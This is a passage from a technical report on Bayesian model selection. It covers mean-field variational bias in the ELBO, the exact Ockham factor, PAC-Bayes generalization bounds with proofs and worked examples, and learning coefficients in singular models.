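The data determine the sum of the coefficients but not how it is divided among the copies. In the true posterior, an increase in one coefficient goes with a decrease in the others. A diagonal q cannot represent this correlation, so it has to make every coefficient precise to keep the sum precise, and the added precision in each coefficient increases the penalty.

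The last column is surprising because diagonal posteriors are usually thought to be too narrow. With two copies, the diagonal q understates the variance of each coefficient by a factor of 26 but overstates the variance of their sum by a factor of 2. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that in Bayesian linear regression with the same prior variance for every parameter, a diagonal q overstates the variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, unless the true posterior is itself diagonal. They also show that the ratio of q's variance to the true variance averages exactly 1 over the eigenvectors of the true covariance. For two copies, the ratios are 1.98 for the sum and 0.02 for the difference.

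### Fitting signal and noise with a restricted posterior

Errors in the penalty matter most when it is used to choose a model. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, studied this for linear regression with R features and unknown signal and noise levels. The prediction is σ_f times a weighted sum of the features, the noise has variance σₙ², and each weight has prior variance 1. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the expected squared signal divided by the expected squared noise, which is tr(H)/n in the notation used here.

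They choose σ_f and σₙ by maximizing the ELBO, alternating between updates to q and updates to the two levels. The noise update is

σₙ² = (1/n) [sum of squared errors + σ_f² tr(ΦᵀΦS)],

where Φ is the matrix of features. The second term is the variance of the predictions at the training inputs. If q overstates it, the update attributes too much of the data to noise. The same quantity is in the denominator of the update for σ_f, so the signal estimate also becomes too small.

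With the full covariance, the second term divided by σₙ² is tr(HA⁻¹), or γ, and the update settles where the misfit equals n − γ, which is MacKay's condition. With a diagonal covariance, Σ Hᵢᵢ/(1 + Hᵢᵢ) replaces γ. Harvey and colleagues prove that this sum is never smaller than γ. The diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix have the same total as its eigenvalues and are at least as even. Because x/(1 + x) flattens out as x grows, more even values with the same total give a larger sum. A diagonal posterior therefore overcounts the effective parameters, giving 50 instead of 0.99 in the example of 100 identical copies.

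They prove results for three restricted covariances:

| Covariance of q | Variance of training predictions | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | too high | too low | too high |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | too high | too low | too high |
| Low-rank | too low | too high | too low |

The low-rank-plus-diagonal form represents k of the weights exactly, along with how the others depend on them, and treats the remaining variation as independent. It therefore has the same bias as a diagonal posterior, but only for the other R − k weights. The low-rank form replaces that remaining variation with a tiny fixed variance. This makes the KL divergence very large, but the part from those directions no longer depends on the signal or noise level, so it does not restrain a fit that follows the noise. Harvey and colleagues know of no one who has used the low-rank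 form in practice, and include it for contrast.

The theorems compare one round of updates from the same starting values, so they don't establish where repeated updates end. For a diagonal posterior, we can complete the argument using the gap between the log evidence and the ELBO, which is ½ Σ log(1 + Hᵢᵢ) − ½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ). The inequality above implies that this gap never shrinks as the signal-to-noise ratio rises. Since the ELBO is the log evidence minus this gap, the ratio that maximizes the ELBO can be lower than the one that maximizes the log evidence, but not higher.

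Harvey and colleagues also ran the updates 1,000 times on each of 500 simulated data sets, each with 20 points from a random smooth curve. The signal variance was 1 and the noise variance 0.01, so the true ratio was about 100. The model had 1,024 random wave-shaped features. Averaged over the data sets, the diagonal and low-rank-plus-diagonal posteriors underestimated the ratio, and the low-rank posterior overestimated it. Both errors shrank as the rank k approached 1,024, where the covariance is unrestricted. In one illustrated data set with k = 512, the diagonal and low-rank-plus-diagonal posteriors were visibly too uncertain even near the training points, while the low-rank fit followed the noise.

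This setting is hard because it has about 50 features per data point. When they used 100 features and increased the data to up to 10,000 points, the diagonal estimate approached the true ratio. They proved their results only for linear regression, where H does not depend on the weights. A neural network might move to weights whose uncertainties are less correlated, as Hinton and van Camp hoped, but linear regression can reduce the correlations only by lowering the signal-to-noise ratio.

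Fitting the prior variance as well does not fix the diagonal posterior. The update sets the prior variance to (|m|² + tr S)/R, and a diagonal S has too small a trace, so the prior becomes too narrow and lowers the ratio further. For the low-rank posterior, fitting the prior variance prevents the overestimate, but only because the prior variance collapses to the tiny fixed value. Reweighting the likelihood can also correct the low-rank-plus-diagonal estimate, but the right weight depends on how much of the true covariance q can represent, so it becomes another setting to tune.

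### The exact penalty at the peak

Another way to avoid the Laplace approximation is to rearrange Bayes' rule at a single point. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, evaluate it at the most probable parameters:

log P(D | M) = log P(D | w_MP, M) − log [P(w_MP | D, M)/P(w_MP | M)].

They call the last term, the log ratio of posterior to prior density at the fitted value, the model's "flexibility". It equals minus the log of the Occam factor. The equation holds for any model with a proper prior and a positive posterior density at the fitted value. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the flexibility is the distance penalty plus the log-determinant penalty, with no γ/2 term.

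The KL divergence is the average of the same log ratio over the posterior. When the posterior and prior are both Gaussian, this average is γ/2 less than the log ratio at the posterior's peak.

Rougier and Priebe regard MacKay's argument for the Occam factor as suggestive but not compelling, because it relies on a Laplace approximation that can be poor for models with very many parameters or unusual priors. Their identity removes this objection to the interpretation, but it doesn't make the penalty easier to compute, because the posterior density at the peak has the evidence in its denominator and is therefore as hard to compute as the evidence itself.

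The identity shows that subtracting a different penalty from the peak log likelihood is the same as adding the flexibility minus that penalty to the log evidence. For the unknown mean with a prior standard deviation of 10, the BIC subtracts 2.30 nats, whereas the flexibility is 4.61. Using the BIC here in effect multiplies the evidence for the free mean by about ten, and Rougier and Priebe argue that such an adjustment needs a reason.

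## The same cost in PAC-Bayes bounds, from 1998

Hinton and van Camp used the KL divergence of a posterior from its prior to measure the length of a message. In 1998 and 1999, David McAllester proved that the same divergence limits how far a predictor's loss on new data can exceed its loss on the training data. The proof does not assume that the model or the prior is correct.

### McAllester's guarantee

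Under a PAC guarantee, the test loss is at most the training loss plus some gap, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random training sample. The data points must be independent draws from one source, but the source can be anything. Bayesian methods can use prior knowledge, but their usual justification assumes that the prior is right. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, combined the two by letting the analyst put her expectations into a prior while keeping the PAC guarantee. The guarantee still holds if the prior is bad, but it is weaker.

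The simplest theorem is about a countable list of predictors with prior probabilities P(w), which the analyst fixes before seeing the data. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor on the list satisfies

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + √([log(1/P(w)) + log(1/δ)] / 2n).

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 equally probable classifiers and 1,000 data points. The best classifier misclassifies 26% of the points. With δ = 0.05, the bound adds 6.2 percentage points, so the classifier's error rate on new data is at most 32.2%, with 95% confidence.

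With a continuous parameter, any single value has prior probability zero, so the gap is infinite. Another of McAllester's 1998 theorems avoids this by drawing w at random from a region U, using the prior restricted to U. The penalty is then log(1/P(U)), where P(U) is the fraction of the prior volume inside U. For the unknown mean with a prior standard deviation of 10, the region within 0.1 of the observed average has prior probability 0.0080, so the penalty is 4.83 nats. *Position* (2025) discusses a later bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis in which U contains every function that classifies the training data without error, so P(U) is the evidence.

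The 1999 theorem allows any posterior q and replaces log(1/P(U)) with KL(q‖prior). For a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 centered on the observed average, the KL term is 4.11 nats.

### Proof of the linear bound

The easiest version to prove is linear in the KL divergence. Alquier attributes it essentially to Olivier Catoni, and the steps below slightly rearrange Alquier's proof. E_q and E_prior denote averages over parameters drawn from q and from the prior. The loss is between 0 and 1, and β is any positive number chosen before seeing the data.

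1. **Hoeffding's inequality.** Fix one w. Its n training losses are independent, with mean L(w). A variable confined to [0, 1] has variance at most ¼, and Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of exp(β[L(w) − L̂(w)]) over all possible samples is at most exp(β²/8n).
2. **Averaging over the prior.** This limit is the same for every w, so it also holds after averaging over the prior. Let Z = E_prior exp(β[L(w) − L̂(w)]). The prior does not depend on the sample, so the two averages can change places, and the average of Z over samples is at most exp(β²/8n).
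3. **Markov's inequality.** A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, log Z ≤ β²/8n + log(1/δ).
4. **Change of measure.** For any function h and any distribution q, E_q[h] ≤ KL(q‖prior) + log E_prior[exp h]. To see this, multiply the prior by exp h and normalize. The KL divergence of q from the resulting distribution is the right-hand side minus the left, and it cannot be negative.

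Setting h = β(L − L̂) in step 4, using step 3 and dividing by β gives

E_q[L] ≤ E_q[L̂] + [KL(q‖prior) + log(1/δ)]/β + β/8n.

Because the random event in step 3 does not involve q, the inequality holds for all q at once whenever that event occurs, including a q chosen after looking at the data. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) states the bound in the same form for losses up to any fixed maximum B, with the last term multiplied by B².

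### The square-root bound

The linear bound needs a value of β in advance. The square-root bound avoids this by using a different function in step 4, h = 2(n − 1)Δ², where Δ is the amount by which L exceeds L̂, or zero if it does not. By Hoeffding's inequality, Δ is at least x with probability at most exp(−2nx²), and integrating shows that the average of exp h over samples is at most n. The remaining steps limit E_q[Δ²], and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so

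E_q[L] ≤ E_q[L̂] + √([KL(q‖prior) + log(n/δ)] / 2(n − 1)).

*PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003), the journal version of the 1999 paper, proves this with slightly larger constants because it bounds deviations in both directions.

The table shows the gap for the running example, with n = 100, an observed average of 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Each q is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The gaps apply to any loss between 0 and 1, because the bound holds for every q, however the analyst chose it.

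| Model | KL divergence (nats) | Gap, linear bound with β = 100 | Gap, square-root bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fixed at 0 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.196 |
| Free mean, prior standard deviation 1 | 1.857 | 0.174 | 0.219 |
| Free mean, prior standard deviation 10 | 4.106 | 0.196 | 0.243 |

Most of the gap remains even when the KL divergence is zero. With McAllester's own constants, the last entry would be 0.262 instead of 0.243.

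Suppose an observation counts as an error if it is more than 1 unit from w. If the observations are spread around 0.3 like a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the training loss is 0.339 for the null model and 0.320 for either free-mean posterior. The square-root bound on test loss is then 0.535 for the null model, 0.538 for the free mean with the narrower prior and 0.563 with the wider one. The bound is slightly better for the null model than for the free mean with the narrower prior, whereas the evidence is 8.6 times as high for the latter. All three bounds are far above the actual test loss of about a third, so their order is a weak guide to which predictor is better.

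### The Gibbs posterior and the evidence

For fixed β, the best q minimizes E_q[L̂] + KL(q‖prior)/β. Setting h = −βL̂ in the change of measure shows that this sum is never less than

−(1/β) log E_prior[exp(−βL̂)],

and equals it only if q is proportional to P(w) exp(−βL̂(w)). This distribution is called the Gibbs posterior.

McAllester showed that a Gibbs posterior also minimizes the square-root bound, at least for a finite set of predictors. The data then determine β, and the equation for it can have several solutions. He also showed that, under mild conditions, the best bound is close to the minimum over training losses ℓ of ℓ + √(log(1/p(ℓ))/2n), where p(ℓ) is the prior density of parameters whose training loss is ℓ. A slightly higher training loss can give a better bound if many more parameters achieve it.

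So far the loss has been arbitrary. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, took the loss to be the negative log likelihood and set β = n. Then exp(−nL̂(w)) is the likelihood, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior, and the prior average of the likelihood is the evidence. The smallest value of the objective is therefore

min over q of {E_q[L̂] + KL(q‖prior)/n} = −(1/n) log P(D | M).

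This is the ELBO identity divided by −n. What Germain and colleagues added was its place in a guarantee about test loss. They credit earlier observations of the link to Tong Zhang and Peter Grünwald. If the negative log likelihood always lies between a and b, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior's average test loss is at most

a + [(b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b))] × [1 − e^a (δ P(D | M))^(1/n)].

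This bound depends on the data only through the evidence, so among models with the same a and b, the one with the highest evidence has the lowest bound.

### The log determinant per observation

Under the quadratic approximation, the best Gaussian q has covariance A⁻¹, as in the coding argument. Inserting it into E_q[L̂] + KL/n gives

L̂(w_MP) + (1/n) [|w_MP|²/2τ² + ½ log det(I + τ²H)].

The bound contains the log-determinant penalty divided by n, and the γ/2 terms cancel as before. *Flatness After All?* (2025) gives the expression without the division by n, as an approximation to the negative log evidence for a Gaussian prior with any precision matrix. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, inserts the exact Gaussian posterior of a linear model and obtains a sum of logarithms of the same form.

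The penalty matters less in the bound because it is divided by n. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the penalty of 4.605 nats lowers the odds for the free mean by a factor of 100, but it adds only 0.046 to the bound on the loss per observation. With 10,000 observations, the penalty would rise to 6.908 nats but add only 0.0007 to the bound. A tiny advantage on each observation can decide a model comparison, which adds up evidence over the whole data set, but may be negligible in a bound on test loss, which concerns the next observation.

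### Unbounded log likelihood

Extending the bounds from bounded losses to log likelihood is difficult because Gaussian noise gives a distant observation an arbitrarily large loss, and Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies. Germain and colleagues' first solution is to give zero prior probability to any parameter whose loss can leave the interval from a to b, which excludes ordinary Gaussian regression. Capping the loss would restore the inequality, but exp(−nL̂) would then no longer be the likelihood.

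The other steps of the proof still work if the moment term

log E_prior E_sample exp(β[L(w) − L̂(w)])

replaces β²/8n. The question is whether this term is finite. For the unknown mean it has an exact answer. If w is a distance u from the true mean, the average over samples is proportional to exp(½β²u²/(n + β)). Averaging that over a Gaussian prior gives a finite result only if

τ²β² < n + β.

At β = n, this requires τ² < 2/n. With 100 observations, the prior standard deviation must be below 0.14, so the term is infinite for both priors in the example and for MacKay's best width of 0.28. With a prior standard deviation of 1, β cannot exceed 10.5. The evidence is well defined in all these cases, but this bound gives no guarantee at β = n.

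Germain and colleagues handle unbounded losses by assuming sub-gamma tails. For squared error with Gaussian inputs of variance σ², their condition at β = n requires a prior variance below 1/(2σ²), whatever the sample size. But they average over the prior separately for each observation and multiply the n averages. This product can understate the moment term because all n losses share the same w. In the unknown-mean example, the average for one observation is finite for any τ² below 2, but the average for n observations together is finite only for τ² below 2/n.

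In *On the generalization of bayesian deep nets for multi-class classification*, Adi, Nemcovsky and colleagues (2020) point out that log likelihood is unbounded even for a finite set of labels, because large enough weights can make a wrong prediction arbitrarily confident. For linear classifiers with a Gaussian prior, they control the moment term for β up to a limit proportional to √n/τ. Reaching β = n requires a prior variance of order 1/n, the same scaling as in the unknown-mean example. On MNIST images of handwritten digits, they could estimate the moment term directly only up to β = 5 for a linear model and 25 for small networks, whereas standard bounds would use at least 240.

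*On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Gat, Adi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the uniform limit on the loss with limits on its average and on the average squared size of its gradient with respect to the inputs. Its bounds require the inputs for each label to be Gaussian, and its main results also require the classes to be balanced in a certain sense. The original theorem did not need these assumptions about the source of the data.

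### How much weight the divergence should have

Even for losses between 0 and 1, setting β = n keeps the term β/(8n) at 1/8 however large the sample is. (Germain and colleagues get ½ because they use a looser form of Hoeffding's inequality.) With β = √n, both this term and the KL term shrink to zero if the KL divergence grows slowly enough. With 10,000 observations, a prior standard deviation of 10 and the ordinary posterior, the gap is 0.126 at β = n and 0.095 at β = √n. The best β, about 870, would give 0.022.

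Another bound of Catoni's avoids part of the problem:

E_q[L] ≤ [1 − exp(−(β/n) E_q[L̂] − (KL + log(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−β/n)).

With β = n = 100, a KL divergence of 4.106 and zero training loss, this bound limits the test loss to 0.108, compared with 0.196 for the linear bound. But if the training loss stays at 0.32 as the sample grows, the bound approaches 0.43, which is still 0.11 above the training loss.

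*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) shows that Bayesian prediction itself can overfit when the model is wrong, which suggests that the leftover gap is more than a weakness of the proof. The rule it studies minimizes a training term plus λ times the KL divergence, where λ = 1 corresponds to Bayesian inference with a fitted noise level and λ plays roughly the role of n/β. Suppose some posterior with a small KL divergence has a 10% error rate. In the worst case, the error rate of the λ = 1 rule converges to 28% as the data accumulate. Increasing λ with the sample size, ideally at a rate of about √n, brings the error rate down to 10%. If λ grows faster than n, the rule underfits instead. The paper's examples of overfitting also apply to the full Bayesian posterior, but it leaves open whether the same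 upper limits hold there.

These are worst cases, with data sources built to make the rule fail, but they show that no better proof could remove the problem for every source. The weight β = n comes from assuming the likelihood is correct, and a guarantee without that assumption generally requires more weight on the prior.

The square-root bound changes the weight automatically. Differentiating it with respect to the covariance of a Gaussian q gives the same equation as the linear bound with

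β* = 2√(2(n − 1)[KL + log(n/δ)]).

The best covariance is therefore (β*H/n + I/τ²)⁻¹, where H/n is the curvature of the training loss. It equals A⁻¹ only if β* = n. Suppose a bounded loss has the same curvature near its minimum as the log likelihood in the example, with a prior standard deviation of 10. For n = 100, β* is about 96, so the two covariances are almost equal. For n = 10,000, β* is only about 1,180, and the best q is 2.9 times wider than the Bayesian posterior. The square-root bound still holds with A⁻¹, but it is larger than necessary.

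### The price of tuning the prior

Step 2 of the proof exchanges two averages, which is valid only if the prior does not depend on the training sample. MacKay's method of choosing τ² by maximizing the evidence violates this condition. In the example, it gives a prior standard deviation of 0.28 and a KL divergence of 1.10 nats. With these values the square-root bound would give a gap of 0.210, but the proof does not guarantee that bound for a prior chosen this way.

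A valid alternative is to list K candidate widths in advance and apply the theorem to each with δ/K in place of δ. The probability that any of the K statements fails is then at most δ, so the analyst can choose any width on the list. This argument, called a union bound, adds a log K term beside the KL divergence. For the five widths from 0.01 to 100 used earlier, the extra term is 1.61 nats. Choosing a width of 1 from that list gives a gap of 0.236, compared with 0.219 from fixing that width beforehand and 0.243 from fixing a width of 10.

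Averaging the evidence over the same five widths carries a similar penalty. The average is at least a fifth of the largest term, so its log is at most log 5, or about 1.6 nats, below the log evidence for the best width. In the example, the odds fall from 8.6 to 3.5, a loss of 0.9 nats. The loss is this small mainly because the width of 0.1 explains the data nearly as well as the best one.

Choosing the inverse temperature from a grid also adds a term to the bound, which increases with the size of the grid. Alquier recommends a geometric grid, whose size grows only like log n. For n = 100, the grid 1, e, e², e³, e⁴ has five values, and with a prior standard deviation of 10 the best of them gives a gap of 0.228. This is slightly smaller than the gap from the square-root bound, which needs no grid but contains a log n term.

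Choosing between whole models works the same way. If model j has weight p(j), fixed in advance, and the weights add up to 1, Alquier's bound contains KL + log(1/p(j)). For log likelihood at β = n, minimizing over q leaves −log P(D | Mⱼ) − log p(j), apart from terms common to all the models. If the weights are the prior probabilities of the models, the model with the smallest value has the highest posterior probability. The term log(1/p(j)), which comes from the union bound, thus plays the same role as the prior odds in Bayes' rule, except that the weights in the bound need not express anyone's beliefs.

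### From random draws to one fitted model

The bounds so far limit the average loss of parameters drawn from q. People usually deploy one fitted network, often the one at the center of q, and a low average doesn't guarantee that this network has a low test loss.

A bound for one random draw follows from almost the same proof. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + [log(q(w)/P(w)) + log(1/δ)]/β + β/8n.

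In a bound for a single model drawn from the posterior q, the log density ratio at that model replaces its average, the KL divergence. At the peak of the posterior, this ratio is Rougier and Priebe's flexibility. In the example with the wide prior, it is 4.61 nats at the peak and k²/2 nats less at a draw k posterior standard deviations away. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) describes the resulting procedure, called disintegration, in which one learns q, draws a single model from it and deploys that model with its own guarantee. The draw must be random, so the bound does not apply to someone who deliberately picks the peak.

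*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) shows that, with high probability, the generalization error of a single draw from a Gibbs posterior decreases as the total prior volume of hypotheses with similar or lower training error increases. This is close to the original meaning of the Occam factor.

If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, averaging the predictions of all the models in q gives a predictor whose loss is at most the models' average loss, by Jensen's inequality. Classification error is not convex, but a majority vote can be wrong only when models with at least half the weight of q are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the models' average error rate. This factor of two can make a good bound useless. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives a general method for extracting a guarantee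 for one predictor and applies it to majority votes. The resulting bounds were up to twice as tight as those of popular alternatives, but the predictors were sometimes less accurate.

Another argument applies to classifiers with a wide margin between the score of the right label and that of the highest-scoring wrong label. If random changes to the weights rarely alter the outputs by more than a quarter of the margin, a bound for the randomized network also covers the fixed one. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, choose the covariance of these changes to minimize the KL divergence subject to that condition. Unlike the spherical covariance used in most earlier work, theirs depends on how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. It does not depend on the Hessian of the loss. Their starting bound has a gap of 4√([KL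 + log(6n/δ)]/(n − 1)). For n = 100 and δ = 0.05 this is 1.23 even with a KL divergence of zero, so an argument of this type needs far more data than the running example has.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculate the exact cost of replacing random draws with the mean of q, written w̄:

(L(w̄) − E_q[L]) − (L̂(w̄) − E_q[L̂]).

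Each bracket compares the loss at the mean with the average loss around it. To second order, the cost is ½ tr[(Ĥ − H_test)S], where Ĥ and H_test are the Hessians of the training and test losses at w̄, and S is the covariance of q. The cost is positive when the training loss is more sharply curved than the test loss in the directions where q is wide. For the unknown mean with squared error, the two curvatures are equal, so the cost is exactly zero.

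This quantity generally can't be computed because it depends on the test loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound it simultaneously for all means within a given radius, using the smoothness of the loss and flatness measures computed from the training data. The extra terms vanish as the sample grows, and the result applies to the fitted model itself, without a margin condition or a random draw. But it requires limits on the curvature of the network's output and a smooth loss, which rules out the plain error rate.

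### What each method takes as given

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the models under consideration, even if all of them are wrong, so a poor model can have a posterior probability near 1 because the others are worse. A PAC-Bayes bound on such a model would include its high training loss and so give a high limit on the test loss, but it would not show which model is closest to the truth.

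The bound instead requires independent observations, because Hoeffding's inequality in step 1 fails if they depend on one another. The evidence can compare models of a time series, since each model specifies how one observation depends on the last. Posterior odds are conditional on the observed data, whereas the 95% in a PAC-Bayes bound is the proportion of possible samples for which the bound holds, not the probability that it holds for this sample.

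In the running example, the odds of 0.90 for the free mean are calculated for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise were skewed, or three times larger, those odds would be wrong, but the gap of 0.243 would still hold for any loss between 0 and 1.

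## Singular models and changes of coordinates, from 2001

The log determinant enters both the evidence and the PAC-Bayes bound through a quadratic approximation around one fitted point. In ordinary models, the approximation improves with more data. In singular models, the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at the true parameters, and more data can make the approximation worse. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe found what replaces the log determinant in these models. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) dates his papers on this to 1999 and 2001. Curvature also depends on the coordinates, so the same fitted function can have different penalties.

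### A product of two parameters

In the model y = abx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, let a and b have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. If y is pure noise, every point with ab = 0 is correct, and these points form the two coordinate axes. If x² averages 1 over n observations and the noise happens to be uncorrelated with x, the negative log likelihood exceeds its minimum by ½na²b².

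The posterior peaks at a = b = 0. All second derivatives of a²b² are zero there, so H = 0 and the distance and log-determinant penalties are both zero. The data rule out every point where |ab| is much larger than 1/√n, but the Laplace approximation gives an Occam factor of 1, as if they had ruled out nothing.

The exact factor takes two steps. For fixed a, the likelihood is Gaussian in b, and integrating over b gives (1 + na²)^(−½). The Occam factor is the average of this over the prior for a:

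(1/√(2π)) ∫ (1 + na²)^(−½) exp(−a²/2) da.

When |a| is above 1/√n, the first factor is about 1/(√n |a|). The integral of 1/|a| from 1/√n to 1 is ½ log n, and including negative values of a doubles it to log n. The Occam factor is therefore of order (log n)/√n, and the penalty, which is its negative log, is ½ log n − log log n plus a bounded remainder. The table gives the penalty in nats.

| Observations | Laplace at a = b = 0 | ½ log n − log log n | Exact | BIC |
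|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.38 | 3.15 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4.28 | 5.10 | 13.82 |

BIC counts two full parameters, so its penalty is log n. The true penalty is even smaller than that of the one-parameter model y = cx with the same prior variance, whose penalty is 2.31 nats for 100 observations. The product of two Gaussian variables has a density that rises to infinity at zero, so the two-parameter model puts more of its prior probability on slopes near zero.

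Real noise has some correlation with x. If the estimated slope is one standard error above zero, the off-diagonal entries of H at the origin are −√n instead of zero. The origin is then a saddle point, and the posterior has two peaks, one on each side of it. Summing the Laplace approximations at the two peaks overestimates the log evidence by 0.4 nats for 100 observations, 0.9 for 10,000 and 1.7 for a million. The error grows because the Laplace penalty now rises only as ¼ log n.

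### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces curvature with volume. Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds the lowest the model can achieve, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters with K(w) below ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) behaves like a constant times

ε^κ [log(1/ε)]^(m−1).

The exponent κ is the learning coefficient, the rate at which the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Most papers write the coefficient as λ, which this report uses for eigenvalues, and also use its name from algebraic geometry, the real log canonical threshold.

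If K is quadratic with positive curvature in all d directions, the near-optimal region is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so κ = d/2 and m = 1. For y = abx, the near-optimal region is |ab| < √(2ε). With a and b uniform between −1 and 1 for simplicity, the fraction of the square with |ab| < t is t[1 + log(1/t)]. Setting t = √(2ε) gives κ = ½, and the logarithm gives m = 2.

The link to the evidence is that a parameter with excess loss K(w) has its likelihood reduced by a factor of roughly exp(−nK(w)). Only parameters with K(w) up to about 1/n contribute much, so the evidence is roughly the best likelihood times V(1/n). Hence

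−log P(D | M) = n L̂(w₀) + κ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where w₀ is any parameter with the lowest expected loss. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, state this expansion and recover the BIC as the case κ = d/2, m = 1. *Evidence bounds in singular models* gives d/2 as the largest possible value of κ.

A direction with no curvature can still add a penalty that grows with n. Suppose K = a² + b⁴. The near-optimal region has a width of order ε^½ along a and ε^¼ along b, so κ = ¾. The log determinant at the minimum includes the ½ log n penalty for a but omits the ¼ log n penalty for b.

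*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) defines a model as regular for a given source of data if it has a single best parameter and the Hessian of the expected loss is positive definite there, and as singular otherwise. The theory relies on a condition that holds if the model is regular or contains the true distribution, but can fail if the model is singular and does not contain the true distribution. This gap is important because neural networks trained on real data are usually in the second group.

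### Calculating the coefficient

Wang and Yang define κ through the integral of K(w)^s over the prior. The integral is finite for positive s and, as s decreases, first becomes infinite at s = −κ. For K = a²b² on the unit square, the integral is 1/(2s + 1)², which diverges at s = −½, so κ = ½. The square in the denominator gives m = 2.

For most models this integral has no simple form. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can turn a function like K into a product of powers near each of its zeros. If coordinate i appears in K with power kᵢ, and in the volume factor of the coordinate change with power hᵢ, then κ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. The function a²b² already has this form, and both coordinates give ½.

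Finding such coordinates is usually impractical. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present the first algorithm that calculates the exact coefficient at a given point for any polynomial in two parameters. They applied it to networks with power activation functions and weights shared across layers. In some of these networks, the coefficient fell with more layers, so a deeper network could be less complex in this sense.

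Larger models require sampling. In the expansion, lowering the inverse temperature from n to n/log n makes n times the average excess training loss approximately κ log n. Averaging the training loss over draws from this flatter posterior therefore estimates the evidence without a Hessian, which is the idea behind the 2012 criterion. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the usual sampler for large networks is not guaranteed to converge, and they offer their exact values as a check on it.

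The same coefficient determines the complexity penalty in Wang and Yang's PAC-Bayes bound for Gibbs posteriors. They assume that the losses do not have heavy tails and that, near the best parameters, the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. The bound on the average excess loss then falls like (κ log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n rate of the square-root bound. They calculate or bound κ for low-rank matrix completion and for ReLU networks.

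### Zero eigenvalues in linear models

The log determinant can still be usable when some eigenvalues are zero. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* studies linear regression with d parameters when the data can determine only r combinations of them. Each combination contributes ½ to the learning coefficient κ, so κ = r/2, while the BIC uses d/2.

The experiments used six parameters and compared the BIC's approximation to the log evidence with the exact value as the sample grew. The error should change by −(6 − r)/2 nats for each unit increase in log n, although one proposition in the paper has the opposite sign. The measured slopes were −2.50 for r = 1, −1.49 for r = 3 and 0.07 for r = 6, all close to the prediction. When the BIC's penalty used r/2 instead of d/2, no slope exceeded 0.07.

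Only the BIC fails here, although the paper describes this as a failure of "Laplace/BIC". The exact evidence in its first proposition contains ½ log det(I + τ²H), in which a zero eigenvalue contributes log 1 = 0. The log-likelihood of a linear model with Gaussian noise is quadratic everywhere, so a direction with no curvature at the peak is flat along its whole length. In y = abx, however, the curvature in b is zero at the origin but na² elsewhere on the a axis, and no single Hessian can represent both.

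Even with the correct slope, the approximation omits a constant. In a second experiment, the paper describes the same three-dimensional subspace with either three or six columns. The exact log evidences are −297.53 and −297.76, almost equal, as they should be. The BIC gives −293.80 and −301.75, wrongly favoring three columns by 8 nats. A penalty of (r/2) log n removes this false preference, but it gives −293.80 for both, almost 4 nats too high. The paper also proposes estimating κ from the slope of the log evidence against log n. This works only after subtracting the best log likelihood, and the paper's formula has an extra factor of ½ that would halve the estimate.

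### Log determinants under a change of coordinates

Wang and Yang point out that κ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters that has a convergent power series. The log determinant of H does not. Let w = g(v) define new parameters v, and let B be the matrix of first derivatives of g. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian becomes BᵀHB, and therefore

log det(BᵀHB) = log det H + 2 log |det B|.

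The evidence does not change, because the prior density gains a factor of |det B| that offsets the change in the volume element. The KL divergence does not change either. In the Laplace formula, |det B| multiplies the prior density at the peak and divides det(A)^(−½), and these two effects cancel if g is linear.

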